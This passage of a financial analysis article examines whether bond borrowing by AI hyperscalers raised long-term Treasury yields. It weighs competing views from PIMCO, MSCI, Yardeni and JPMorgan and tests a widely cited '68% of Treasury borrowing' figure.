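The last channel works even if the total amount of corporate debt stays the same. Banks sell many fixed-rate bonds but usually swap them into floating-rate debt, which cancels out the interest-rate risk they add to the market. AI companies tend to keep the fixed rate, so when their bonds replace bank bonds, investors as a group end up with more interest-rate risk.

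De Vere and colleagues looked for this effect in market prices. Extra duration from any source should raise 30-year yields relative to ten-year yields, but duration from swaps should also make Treasuries look expensive compared with swaps. They found that the gap between 30- and ten-year yields had become more sensitive to the term premium on all three measures they tried. The comparison with swaps moved as they expected on two measures and slightly the other way on the third. These results are suggestive, but they don't measure how much AI borrowing has raised yields.

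### The case that the effect is small

PIMCO's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* calls the idea that AI debt lifted long Treasury yields overstated. PIMCO attributed 13 basis points of the rise in the ten-year yield in the first months of 2026 to a higher term premium, and most of the rest to changing expectations of the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Even if AI had caused all 13, that would add about $290 million a year to hyperscalers' interest costs on $220 billion of bonds.

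MSCI argued in September that investors can treat a very safe company's bond as a substitute for a Treasury, so a new Alphabet bond with a very small spread takes money that might have gone to the government. As the spread widens, the bond becomes less like a Treasury and appeals to different buyers. MSCI also expected wider spreads to discourage hyperscalers from borrowing, and thought banks might be close to the limit of the hyperscaler business they can support.

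The first part of this is persuasive for Oracle, whose 8% bonds hardly compete with Treasuries. It is weaker for Microsoft, whose bonds carry a spread of 65 basis points. MSCI itself accepts that funds tracking a broad bond index choose between Treasuries and all investment-grade debt. The second part hasn't come true yet. Four hyperscalers sold nearly $67 billion of bonds in about a week that autumn, after spreads had widened, and forecasters expect even more borrowing in 2027.

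The investment strategist Ed Yardeni holds nearly the opposite view. Ma quotes him as saying that demand for AI bonds has been so strong that their spreads have barely widened, and Treasury yields have had to rise instead. His claim about spreads fits the corporate bond market as a whole, where spreads hardly moved while sales ran 27% ahead of the previous year, but not the hyperscalers, whose average spread on 2035 bonds more than doubled in the year to August. Corporate borrowing may have pushed up Treasury yields, as Yardeni says, but Ma notes that deficits, oil prices and a strong economy also put upward pressure on them.

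### Was AI debt 68% of Treasury borrowing?

*AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, September 2026) reports an estimate by JPMorgan strategist Michael Cembalest. The estimate compares two amounts of new debt, after converting both into ten-year equivalents. It does not mean that AI companies took most of the money that would have gone to the government. A 30-year bond counts for nearly twice its face value in this measure because its price is nearly twice as sensitive to interest rates as a ten-year bond's.

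Cembalest counted about $320 billion of debt sold in 2026 by the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and the special-purpose companies whose data centre leases they back. He put the long-term part at $303 billion in ten-year equivalents. If that is 68% of the Treasury's new long-term borrowing, the Treasury's borrowing would be about $446 billion. Other comparisons give much lower ratios.

| Estimate | AI debt | Treasury debt | Ratio |
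|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan (Cembalest) | $303 billion in ten-year equivalents | About $446 billion of new long-term borrowing | 68% |
| AMRO | $160 billion of dollar bonds from five companies | $800 billion of ten-, 20- and 30-year securities | 20% |
| Dallas Fed, forecast for 2026 | Up to $360 billion in ten-year equivalents | About $2.9 trillion in ten-year equivalents | 12.5% |

The $446 billion figure is far below the $800 billion of long Treasuries sold, presumably because JPMorgan subtracted the old debt they replaced. This makes sense because investors can put the money from a maturing Treasury into a new one. Hyperscalers have little debt to repay, so the same subtraction would barely change their total. But anyone who thinks the 68% compares AI debt with all Treasury sales will overestimate its relative size several times over.

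Tiarsmith says a Goldman Sachs count of about $300 billion of AI-related debt makes the figure more credible. The count supports the amount of AI debt but doesn't show whether 68% is the right comparison with Treasuries.

### An orderly repricing or an early shortage?

In August, JPMorgan's researchers saw the widening spreads as an orderly change in price, but S&P had warned in July that investors were "growing leery of quickly rising leverage". That wariness could be the start of something worse.

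If prices are only adjusting, orders should return once spreads are wide enough, strong companies should keep borrowing at modest cost, and spending plans should survive. If money is running short, wider spreads should attract few new buyers, even the strongest companies should struggle to borrow, and some of them should cut their plans for lack of funding. Both views predict wider spreads, so wider spreads alone can't show which is right.

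The autumn mostly went the way JPMorgan expected. Meta had to offer a spread of 220 basis points but sold more bonds than planned, while Microsoft paid less than half that spread. A general shortage of money would have raised Microsoft's spread more. Oracle's limit on new financing fits the other view better, although it's hard to know whether lenders imposed the limit or Oracle chose it to please its shareholders and keep its rating.

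The next two years will also be a harder test than August was. On the day of Reschke's interview, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast that all six of the largest hyperscalers, counting SpaceX, would spend more cash than they brought in during both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Microsoft expects to do better than that in its current financial year. If S&P is right about the others, they will have to keep raising money from investors for at least two more years, and they can't all wait for good market conditions. S&P's models generally assume that AI revenue speeds up in 2028 and that spending grows more slowly. A delay of even a year would mean more borrowing, just as investors had a new reason to doubt that AI would earn enough to repay it.
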